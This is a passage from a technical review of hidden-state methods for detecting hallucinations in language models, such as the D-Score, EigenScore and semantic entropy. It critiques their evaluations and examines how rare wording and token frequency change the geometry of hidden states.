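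The estimated dimension at the last token was 4.8 for Coburn, 5.1 for Cusack and 7.0 for Garner. Cusack and Garner are equally wrong, so falsehood cannot explain the gap between them. The gap fits the idea that mixing sources raises the dimension, although this is only one of a few examples.

The method was a better detector than the Hidden Score was on FAVA, though the two were tested on different data. The refined version averaged an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama-2-7B and 0.764 for Llama-2-13B across four question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, averaged 0.694 and 0.736. The researchers used the layer just above the one where the total estimated dimension peaks. This choice doesn't use the correctness labels, so it avoids picking the best layer after seeing the results.

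The dimension itself is hard to interpret because the type of question can affect it more than whether the answer is correct. With the basic estimator, correct answers averaged 9.4 and incorrect ones 12.4 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, the averages were 14.5 and 16.6, so a typical correct answer there scored higher than a typical wrong one on TriviaQA. Training Llama-2-7B to follow instructions improved its accuracy but also tended to raise the dimension, even though among individual answers a higher dimension was associated with errors.

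The correctness labels may also be unreliable. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was at least 0.5. *LLM-Check* points out that an answer can contain several hallucinated words without much change in this overlap, and a correct answer in a long sentence can fall below the threshold. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), the AUROC of another detector, EigenScore, fell from 0.82 to 0.69 on one question set when a language model judged correctness instead. Yin and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of correctness, so their result is less likely to depend on this one threshold.

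### Distance from the centre

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, expect hallucinated answers to have less varied token states. Their reasoning is that a faithful response adds new information as it goes along, while a hallucinated one collapses into repetitive, uninformative representations. For each layer $l$, they average the distance between the answer's token states and their mean:

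$$D_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_l^t - c_l\rVert, \qquad c_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_l^t$$

D²HScore then averages $D_l$ over all layers to get a dispersion score. A second score, drift, is computed from the tokens that receive the most attention from the final token, and measures how far their average state moves from each layer to the next. The method rescales both scores and averages them. A high combined score indicates a correct answer.

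Hallucinated answers could have lower dispersion and a higher effective rank at the same time, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the Hidden Score. Dispersion measures how far the token states lie from their mean, not how many directions they extend along. For example, four token states at (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0) have a dispersion of 10 but lie along one direction. The states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a dispersion of only 1 but extend equally along two directions. Dispersion also doubles if every vector doubles in length, so layers with long vectors dominate the average.

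On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dispersion alone reached an AUROC of 0.74 with Llama-3.1-8B, and drift alone reached 0.76. Combining the two usually helped. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, the combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.61 with Qwen1.5-7B to 0.98 with a Llama-8B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Two features of the experiment limit what these results imply about confabulation. First, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually reflects faulty reasoning rather than a made-up fact. Second, Ding and colleagues limit outputs to 1,024 tokens and count any answer that does not exactly match the reference as hallucinated. A reasoning model may reach that limit before it answers, so some of the "hallucinations" could be unfinished responses. Perplexity alone reached 0.92 for the distilled model on Belebele, which suggests that its wrong outputs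 were easy to recognise without using hidden states.

### Counting the strong directions

The D-Score is again based on counting directions. For a matrix $H$, Raimondi and colleagues define $D_\tau(H)$ as the number of singular values within a factor $\tau$ of the largest. This count cannot exceed $\tau^2$ times the stable rank.

With $\tau = 2$, the spectrum 10, 5, 5, 5 has a D-Score of 4 and the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 has a D-Score of 1. With $\tau = 10$, both have a D-Score of 4. The bound connects the score to stable rank only loosely. Stable rank is always at least 1, so the bound is informative only if the D-Score exceeds $\tau^2$, which at $\tau = 10$ requires more than 100 strong directions.

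The detector flags a text when its D-Score exceeds a chosen threshold. Raimondi and colleagues reason that a model can organise a supported text around one coherent interpretation. If a claim in the text contradicts the model's knowledge, the hidden states may have to represent counter-evidence or uncertainty as well as the claim. The researchers express this as a sum $H = S + C$, where $S$ is the coherent component and $C$ is the conflict component.

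Their proposition makes two assumptions. The singular directions of $C$ are orthogonal to those of $S$, and the largest singular value of $C$ is no larger than that of $S$. If $C$ has $q$ singular values of at least $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, then

$$D_\tau(S+C) \ge D_\tau(S) + q$$

Because the directions are orthogonal, the singular values of the sum are those of $S$ together with those of $C$. The largest is still $\sigma_1(S)$, so the cut-off stays the same. Every direction that counted before still counts, and $C$ adds at least $q$ more. For example, suppose $S$ has singular values 10, 6 and 3, and $\tau$ is 4. The cut-off is 2.5 and the D-Score is 3. Adding a $C$ with singular values 4 and 1 raises the D-Score to 4.

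Without orthogonality, the score can fall. If $C$ has one nonzero singular value, 4, and lies along the first direction of $S$, the singular values become 14, 6 and 3. The cut-off rises to 3.5, so the D-Score drops from 3 to 2.

Orthogonality here requires the two components both to point in different directions in the space of hidden states and to vary independently from token to token. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with a coherent part of (10, 0) and a conflict part of (0, 5). The two parts are at right angles, but both tokens have the hidden state (10, 5), so the matrix still has only one direction. A steady signal of doubt throughout an answer could therefore leave the D-Score unchanged.

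Taken literally, the assumption almost rules out a conflict component, because the ranks of $S$ and $C$ cannot add up to more than the number of tokens. In a supported text, $S$ is the entire matrix and usually has full rank already, so no nonzero $C$ could be added. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that exact orthogonality is an idealisation and present the proposition as a sufficient condition, not a full model of hidden states.

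### Added directions need not come from falsehood

The proposition holds whether or not $C$ has anything to do with conflict, because the proof doesn't involve truth, knowledge or doubt. A change of subject, a quotation in another language or a list of unfamiliar surnames could also add strong directions, and the score would rise by the same amount. The link between extra directions and hallucination is a separate hypothesis that only experiments can support.

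The idea of conflict also fits an error like "Paris is the capital of Italy", which contradicts information the model has. It fits less well when the model reads an invented birthday for someone it has never encountered, because there is no stored information for the claim to contradict. Raimondi and colleagues include "lack of support" among the possible contents of $C$, but missing information would have to produce an active signal of its own before it could add a direction. They limit their target to unsupported claims that an ideal probe of the model's internal state would rate as unlikely, and they accept that the detector will miss others.

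Massive activations are also a problem for the D-Score, because it uses an uncentred matrix of all the tokens. When the first token's vector dominates, it keeps $\sigma_1$ nearly constant, so the D-Score counts how many of the remaining directions exceed a nearly fixed cut-off. More tokens or longer vectors can then raise the count, even if the relative strengths of those directions stay the same.

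### How well the D-Score works

Raimondi and colleagues test the D-Score on FAVA-Annotation and compare it with scores from *LLM-Check*. The table gives AUROCs on that dataset and adds the Attention Score from *LLM-Check*, which Raimondi and colleagues leave out. The Attention Score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. Window entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token in the most uncertain stretch of the text.

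| Model | D-Score | Hidden Score | Window entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.629 | 0.584 | 0.569 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.682 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.639 | 0.582 | 0.552 | 0.717 |

The D-Score performs better than the Hidden Score on all three models, but the Attention Score performs better still. A threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of the accurate passages would catch 13% to 18% of the hallucinated ones.

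The second dataset is the summarisation part of RAGTruth, in which a summary counts as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source article. The D-Score reached 0.573 with Llama-2-7B, 0.615 with Llama-3-8B and 0.602 with Vicuna-7B, while the Hidden Score ranged from 0.519 to 0.550. Here the D-Score also beat the Attention Score of 0.542 for Llama-2-7B. An unsupported statement in a summary may still be true, so this dataset tests faithfulness to a document more than confabulation.

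All the D-Score results use the layer that performed best on the evaluation data, so they are somewhat optimistic. By the rough calculation above, the choice of layer alone would be unlikely to produce the AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA. Raimondi and colleagues also found similar AUROCs across a broad range of layers and values of $\tau$, although they show this only for Llama-3-8B on FAVA. A stricter test would choose the layer and $\tau$ on one set of texts and measure performance on another.

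The comparison with perplexity and entropy needs more caution. Perplexity, window entropy and logit entropy (the average uncertainty about the next token) each have the same AUROC, to four digits, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The two models have different vocabularies and training, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same duplicates appear in *LLM-Check*, where the figures originated, and the most likely explanation is a copying error. At least one of the Llama models therefore lacks a reliable baseline. The figures for Vicuna-7B are different, and on that model the D-Score's AUROC is about 0.09 higher than that of the best of the three baselines.

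Raimondi and colleagues tested whether the score works better on errors that a model can recognise. They asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts it had failed to flag. The AUROC for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.670 to 0.725, which they interpret as proof that many of the detector's mistakes come from errors the model cannot recognise.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only 118 texts remained for Llama-3-8B, so the AUROC has a standard error of around 0.05, about as large as the improvement. The AUROC rose by only 0.015 for Vicuna-7B and did not rise for Llama-2-7B. On the Llama-3-8B subset, the Hidden Score improved from 0.571 to 0.622, almost as much as the D-Score. The errors that a model flags may simply be the more blatant ones, in passages that are unusual in other ways.

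Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that "long, diverse, or semantically complex texts" could produce the same spectrum as a hallucination. Length is a particular worry because both datasets count a text as hallucinated if any part of it contains an error. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing an error, a three-sentence text would have a 27% chance of counting as hallucinated, and a ten-sentence text would have a 65% chance. The maximum D-Score also rises with length. A detector that responded only to length could therefore score above 0.5 on such data. Ruling this out would require separate results for short and long texts.

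## Scoring a question from the spread of several sampled answers

Sampling-based detectors collect several of a model's answers to the same question and measure how much they differ, since guesses should vary more than recalled facts. The score applies to the question, not to any one answer.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced the best-known hidden-state score of this kind, EigenScore. They sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, and the score is the log-determinant of their covariance matrix divided by the number of answers, $K$:

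$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad \text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The matrix $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. It does not subtract the average answer, so ten identical answers still produce one large eigenvalue. The other nine eigenvalues would be zero, and their logarithms would be minus infinity, so Chen and colleagues add $\alpha = 0.001$ to every eigenvalue.

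When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B kept answering "the Detroit Red Wings" (the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens). The eigenvalues were 5.235 and nine copies of 0.001. Base-10 logarithms, which match the published scores, give a score of $(0.72 - 27)/10 = -2.63$. When asked where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends, the model gave a different route almost every time. Nine eigenvalues were above the floor of 0.001, and the score was −1.05. Scores above the best threshold, −1.74, counted as hallucinations.

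EigenScore reached AUROCs of 0.80 on CoQA, 0.82 on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), 0.77 on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 0.83 on TriviaQA. The average word overlap between the sampled answers, a much simpler baseline, reached 0.75, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.83. Most of what EigenScore detects can therefore also be detected from the text of the answers.

### Effective rank across answers and layers

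Wang and colleagues replace the log-determinant with effective rank. They sample $m_1$ answers, take the hidden state of each answer's last token at $m_2$ layers, and compute the effective rank of all $m_1 \times m_2$ vectors together. They interpret the result as an effective number of distinct meanings, so a high value is a sign of hallucination.

The main experiments use ten answers and only the middle layer. The AUROC, averaged over four question sets, was 0.764 for Llama-2-7B, 0.755 for Llama-2-13B and 0.777 for Mistral-7B. EigenScore performed practically the same on the same answers, averaging 0.762, 0.752 and 0.771.

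Using more layers didn't help. With the five middle layers, the average for Llama-2-7B was 0.760. Wang and colleagues also tried scoring a single answer by its effective rank over three consecutive layers. The value was about 1.9 for almost every answer, and the AUROC was only 0.57. The useful signal in this method therefore comes from differences between answers rather than changes between layers.

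The results also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. With Mistral-7B, the best version of the method averaged 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, but 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 2.0. It presumably does worse at the extremes because the model repeats even its guesses when there is little randomness and varies even the answers it knows when there is too much.

### Semantic entropy

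Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures the same kind of disagreement from the text alone. A second model judges whether each answer implies the other, and answers that imply each other go into one cluster. If $f_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, the simpler "discrete" version is

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c f_c \log f_c$$

Discrete semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The full version also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

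In Wang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy's scores averaged 0.759, 0.750 and 0.774 on the three models, within about 0.005 of effective rank's scores. Using hidden states took 9.5 seconds per question instead of 11.7 because it made the second model unnecessary, but it did not detect noticeably more errors.

### Later comparisons

Both hidden-state methods did well in tests that judged correctness by similarity to a reference answer, but EigenScore does less well when a language model judges correctness, which is a better standard. *The Illusion of Progress* compares ROUGE-L labels with a language-model judge's labels on three question sets. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge lowered EigenScore's average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.82 to 0.66 on Mistral-7B. Semantic entropy held up better, rising from 0.75 to 0.76 on Llama and falling from 0.78 to 0.71 on Mistral.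 ROUGE-L can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is long, so if long answers also scatter more, detecting length would raise EigenScore's AUROC under ROUGE-L.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the same generated answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the paper's question-answering datasets. The probe in the table is SAPLMA.

| Model | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Word overlap | Probe |
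|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.609 | 0.740 |

Word overlap matched or beat EigenScore on all four models. Li and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, which probably hurt EigenScore, since Chen and colleagues found that it improved as the number of answers rose to about 15. But word overlap used the same five answers. The probe did much better than either, although it had the advantage of training on labelled examples from each dataset.

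Measuring uncertainty within one answer may work as well as sampling several. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose the Calibrated Entropy Score. It compares the average and maximum of the model's uncertainty about each next token with the values typical of that model's answers. They tested the score against 16 other methods in 80 experiments, covering ten models and eight datasets. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of EigenScore, effective rank or semantic entropy.

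That result does not prove that the methods are equally good, and the new score beat semantic entropy in 72% of the experiments. On Llama-3-8B, AUROC across the datasets ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 for EigenScore and from 0.57 to 0.79 for the new score. Another 32 of the experiments used OpenAI models whose hidden states are not public, so they provide little evidence about hidden-state geometry.

EigenScore's poor results in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) are much weaker evidence against the method than they appear. Aiersilan tested three models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, while EigenScore stayed between 0.433 and 0.529. But the datasets supplied a true and a false answer for each prompt. The probes read the supplied answer, whereas EigenScore sampled new answers from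 the prompt alone.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the supplied answers are "Paris" and "Berlin". EigenScore uses neither answer, so it cannot score one higher than the other, and its AUROC must be near 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and does not treat the result as a flaw in sampling methods. *OpenHalDet* gives a fairer estimate of the probes' advantage, 0.12 to 0.22, because the models generated the answers themselves.

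### Confabulations that stay the same

None of these scores can detect a made-up answer that the model repeats in every sample. The same prompt followed by the same answer always produces the same hidden states, so there is no spread to measure. The repeated "Detroit Red Wings" got an EigenScore of −2.63, and so did the repeated "electors", a correct answer to a question about the Holy Roman Empire.

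*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such errors are. The researchers asked four models questions from three datasets, three times each, and kept the questions for which none of the three answers contained the correct one. They call an error "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers agree and "Flickering" if all three differ. One model made a Ghost error by answering "baseball" all three times when asked what sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays.

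Ghost errors made up 59% to 77% of the errors from LLaDA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 16% to 30% of those from Dream. These shares depend on what counts as agreement. When Darshan and colleagues required answers to imply each other, as semantic entropy does, the shares ranged from 7% to 56% across all four models and all datasets. Some ghost errors are also repeated refusals, which are not confabulations.

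Disagreement between sampled answers separated Flickering errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUROCs for Ghost errors were only 0.34 to 0.55. This gap is partly circular, because agreement between answers also defines the two groups of errors. Darshan and colleagues therefore kept the groups fixed and measured the spread of the full responses using vectors from a separate text model. Flickering errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the AUROC gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26.

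Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. On 181 of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17.

Ghost errors can still leave traces inside a model. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A classifier that used only the course of a single run detected their Ghost errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. Sampling suits the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, but Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist.

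Chen and colleagues try to break up repeated errors by clipping extreme activations while the model generates its answers. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012, and one of their examples shows that clipping can cause a correct answer to be flagged. Without clipping, LLaMA-7B consistently named Edward Kenway as the player's character in *Assassin's Creed 4*, which is right, although the dataset's reference answer is "third-person perspective". With clipping, it also named other characters, and the score rose above the threshold. In another example, the model's false claim that Freddie Mercury sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" went undetected even with clipping.

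### How wording affects the scatter

Every sampled answer follows the same prompt, so a rare name in the question cannot by itself make the answers differ. This is an advantage over scores that measure the tokens of a single text. The prompt could still affect how questions rank against each other. For example, EigenScore would rise if a rare name made all ten answer vectors longer. Effective rank would not change if every vector grew by the same factor, but it depends on how large the differences between the vectors are relative to what they share.

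The wording of the answers is a bigger problem. The table below compares three of Chen and colleagues' examples. The effective ranks are approximate and come from the published eigenvalues. The last column is the exponential of discrete semantic entropy, with the answers grouped by hand.

| Question | Sampled answers | EigenScore | Effective rank | Effective number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
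| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | Detroit Red Wings every time | −2.63 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Welch 5, McCarthy 4, Stalin 1 | −1.85 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| When did Mass in Latin stop? | 1969 nine times, 1965 once | −1.59 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

The model's answers about the quotation conflicted much more than its answers about the Mass, yet both hidden-state scores are higher for the Mass. This is because the nine answers giving 1969 took several forms, including "1969", "around 1969" and a full sentence about the Roman Missal. There were six different strings in all, and six eigenvalues above the floor. The full sentence also ends in a full stop, while the short answers end in a digit, so the last-token states come from different kinds of token.

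EigenScore is especially sensitive to such small differences because it is a log-determinant. Raising an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.03 adds about as much to the score as raising it from 0.03 to 1. EigenScore's classification of both questions still counts as correct, because the dataset's answer to the question about the Mass is "from 1967 onwards" and the model's main answer about the quotation, Welch, was right.

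If varied phrasing adds noise, making the answers more uniform should help EigenScore more than semantic entropy. *The Illusion of Progress* provides a rough test, because it also gave the models five examples of the expected answer format. With the language-model judge, EigenScore's average AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.66 to 0.69 on Mistral-7B, while semantic entropy's rose by only 0.01 and 0.02, respectively. The examples may also have changed which questions the models got right, so phrasing might not explain the whole difference.

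Rare entities could also increase scatter because the model has learned less about them. Its answers about an obscure person are more often guesses than its answers about a famous one, and those guesses may vary. A detector should pick up this effect, since missing knowledge leads to confabulation. But a high score would then partly reflect the subject's obscurity, and a model can be right about an obscure person.

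It is less clear that rarity makes the errors themselves more varied. Darshan and colleagues tested whether a subject's popularity predicted which errors were Ghost errors on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The AUROC was 0.41, which does not support the idea that models repeat their errors because the subject is popular.

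## How rare wording changes hidden-state geometry without any falsehood

A list of names contains no claims, so it cannot be false. A model's hidden states may still differ between a list of famous footballers and a list of names from a phone book, because the famous names were far more common in its training text. The difference can begin in the vectors for individual tokens, before the first layer, and grow as the layers combine tokens into words and names.

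### Embedding length

A model stores a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so every later hidden state is a sum that includes the embedding.

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) conjectures, as a possible explanation for its results, that frequent tokens quickly form meaningful groups during training while infrequent ones stay scattered around the edge. If so, a text full of rare tokens would start out with more scattered vectors than a text made of common ones.

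Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, studied thirteen models and compared the length of each token's embedding with the token's count in a large sample of Wikipedia. Rarer tokens tend to have shorter embeddings in Pythia-12B (rank correlation +0.51) and Kimi K3 (+0.50), but longer ones in DeepSeek-V4-Pro (−0.29) and GPT-2 (−0.46). Gemma-4's embeddings all have the same length by design, and its correlation was −0.01.

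These differences matter most for the log-determinant, which depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. Halving one token's vector divides the determinant of the Gram matrix by 4. In a text of 20 tokens, halving the vectors of four rare ones lowers the per-token log-determinant by about 0.28 without changing any vector's direction. Rare tokens should therefore lower this measure at the input in Pythia-12B and raise it in GPT-2, though later layers could preserve or reverse the effect.

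Embedding length also distorts nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two long vectors with unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length. The distance from either one to a very short vector is only about one length. The two nearest neighbours of a typical token are therefore both short vectors at almost the same distance, and estimators such as TwoNN give a higher dimension when those two distances are nearly equal.

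Quemy estimated the dimension of Pythia-12B's token embeddings at 122, using each token's five nearest neighbours. The estimate fell to 17 when he either removed the shortest tenth of the embeddings or scaled all of them to the same length. In GPT-2, the inflation mostly affected tokens with long embeddings. The estimated dimension was above 300 for 54% of the longest quarter, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. Since rarer tokens tend to have longer embeddings in GPT-2, they would tend to get higher estimates.

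Quemy studied only embeddings, but a cluster of unusually short hidden states could cause the same problem in later layers. Yin and colleagues' local-dimension detector is probably less vulnerable, because it uses 500 neighbours, more than a small cluster contains. When Quemy used a method that uses larger neighbourhoods, removing the short embeddings hardly changed the result.

### Outlier dimensions

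Some entries of the hidden-state vector have extreme values for most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 such entries, out of several thousand, in the last layer of each of eight models (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*). These entries, called outlier dimensions, differ from massive activations, which are even larger but occur only on particular tokens.

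In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. The rank correlation between a token's frequency in ordinary text and how often the model predicted it fell from 0.70 to 0.53. With only the outlier dimensions left, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and "the" was by far the most common. Four other models behaved similarly, but the effect was weak in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, and StableLM-12B predicted fewer different tokens without its outlier dimensions.

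These results concern the frequency of the token the model is about to predict, not of the tokens in the prompt. Macocco and colleagues cite earlier work on input tokens, which found that extreme dimensions in the hidden layers of BERT, an older Google model, were larger for more frequent tokens, though the relationship weakened in later layers.

To see how such a relationship would affect the measures, suppose a text has ten tokens, and each token's vector has a part of length 3 in a direction of its own. All ten vectors also share one outlier entry, which is 10 if the tokens are common and 5 if they are rare.

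| Measure | Common tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Participation ratio | 1.17 | 1.70 |
| Stable rank | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| D-Score with τ = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Log-determinant per token | 2.67 | 2.53 |

The rank-type measures rise because the shared direction is less dominant, and the log-determinant falls because the vectors are shorter. The D-Score jumps because its cut-off, a tenth of the largest singular value, drops from 3.2 to 1.6, so the other nine singular values, all equal to 3, are now above it. The tokens differ from each other by the same amount in both cases, so column centring would remove the effect on effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank.

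Real models are less tidy. Macocco and colleagues found that some outlier dimensions increase with the frequency of the predicted token and others decrease.

### Neurons that respond to frequency

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer of small models that raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These token frequency neurons move predictions towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. In Pythia 410M, predictions were closer to those frequencies when the model was less certain about the next token, with a correlation of −0.63 between uncertainty and distance from those frequencies.

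Rare wording is hard to predict, so it should change the activity of these neurons whether or not the text is true, and that would shift hidden states along a particular direction. If every token's hidden state shifted by the same amount, that direction would become more dominant and an uncentred stable rank would probably fall. If only the hidden states near an unfamiliar name shifted, they would add variation between tokens and the rank could rise.

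Rare tokens may also depend on different neurons. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, replaced each neuron's activation in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the change in the model's prediction error. Liu then ranked the neurons by their influence on that error. For common tokens, influence fell steeply and regularly with rank, and the second neuron had about 28% of the influence of the first. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons had more influence than expected from this pattern. Liu matched rare and common tokens for length, part of speech and position in the sentence, so these properties are unlikely to explain the difference.

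The extra neurons that a rare token activates can make activity either more concentrated or more spread out. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of 1, and a rare token adds 20 neurons with an activation of 10. The effective number of active neurons, which is 1 divided by the IPR, falls from 1,000 to about 45. If only one neuron had been active at first, with an activation of 10, adding the same 20 neurons would raise the number from 1 to 21. Liu also measured neurons' influence on the prediction rather than the size of their activations, so the study cannot show which way Brzezinka's measures should move.

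### How familiar combinations become units

Tokens are often arbitrary pieces of words, so a model has to assemble them into something meaningful, a process called detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes early examples, including neurons that respond to "Libertarian" when the model receives it as "Libert" and "arian". A model therefore processes a familiar combination differently from an unfamiliar one, even if their parts are equally common.

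Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *From Tokens to Words*, using 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B splits into two or more tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. The two sets therefore contained much the same tokens in the same positions, and differed mainly in whether the tokens formed real words.

A simple classifier labelled each item a word or a nonword according to which group was most common among the four nearest neighbours of its last token's hidden state. In the first few layers it did little better than chance, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. With the second-to-last token, before the word was complete, its accuracy reached only 61%. A nonword on its own is neither true nor false, so the classifier cannot have detected falsehood. The result shows that words and nonwords occupy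 different regions, but not that either group is more spread out.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how a model combines the pieces of a split word. They took words that have their own token and forced Llama 2 7B to read them in two parts, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", or "err" and "or" for "error". The model reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied the second layer's attention output at the last token from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the final hidden state moved towards the one for "poor". Over about 6,400 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap on average.

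Copying the same output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same scale. Attention in that layer carries information between neighbouring tokens in both cases, but it has a much larger effect when the tokens form one word. The MLP then combines this information with the last token's own vector. This process was mostly complete by the third layer for words split into two pieces and by the seventh for words split into six. All twelve models tested had a similar two-stage process, although it took up to ten layers in some of them.

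The method needs a single-token version of each word, so it cannot be applied to most names. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a token and the tokens before it from that token's hidden state. The probes continued to work for most tokens, but at the last token of a known name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the hidden state for "Wars" seems to lose information about the separate words "Star" and "Wars", perhaps because a representation of the films replaces it. The main test used 5,063 prompts that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, and Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern.

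Feucht and colleagues did not test invented towns or people who are not famous. If the same process does not occur for those names, the last hidden state of "Roman Lewandowicz" would keep more information about its spelling, while the last hidden state of "Robert Lewandowski" would contain more about the footballer. It is hard to say which kind of name should take up more directions, because a set of invented names might vary in spelling as much as a set of famous people varies in profession, nationality and achievements.

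Models also don't combine the tokens of every real word into a single unit. Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B only the hidden state of a word's last token and asked it to repeat the word. For 22.6% of multi-token words, it failed with the hidden states from every layer. Some rare real words may therefore resemble invented ones inside the model.

### Varying and scrambling word combinations

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured how dimension changes when word combinations vary but the frequency of each word stays the same. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots, such as a nationality, a job, a colour and an animal, each with 50 possible words. In one version, they chose each slot's word independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two,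 three or four, so that a particular colour might always come with a particular animal, leaving six, four or three independent choices.

For each version, Lee and colleagues collected the last token's hidden state from 10,000 sentences and measured the linear and nonlinear dimension of the whole set. They defined linear dimension as the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 99% of the variance, and estimated nonlinear dimension with TwoNN. Both were higher when words combined more freely.

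They then shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroyed its meaning but kept the same words. The linear dimension rose and the nonlinear dimension collapsed. The collapse first appeared about 1,000 steps into training, just before the Pythia models began to improve at language tasks, so it probably reflects something the models learn about meaningful sentences. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result when they shuffled ordinary text from three collections. The middle-layer peak in intrinsic dimension became much smaller in all five of their models.

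Linear dimension also correlated with the text's file size after compression with a standard program. In seven of the nine models, the rank correlation was at least 0.86. For nonlinear dimension, the correlations were between −0.36 and 0.05. Each correlation rests on only eight datasets, but the contrast is clear. A linear measure can rise just because the wording is more varied and harder to compress.

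A set of invented names made by freely recombining a small stock of first names and surnames therefore resembles the freest version of the template, and its linear dimension may be higher for that reason alone. A set in which no first name or surname appears twice would avoid this problem.

However, the experiment does not test rarity itself. Even the restricted sentences were arbitrary, so their combinations were probably as rare in the training text as those in the free sentences. The shuffled sentences come closer to testing rarity, because scrambling the word order makes almost every sequence rare, but it also makes the text incoherent. Rare wording can be coherent, as in "Roman Lewandowicz plays for a club in Gdańsk", an ordinary sentence that contains a rare name.

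### Familiar text and genre

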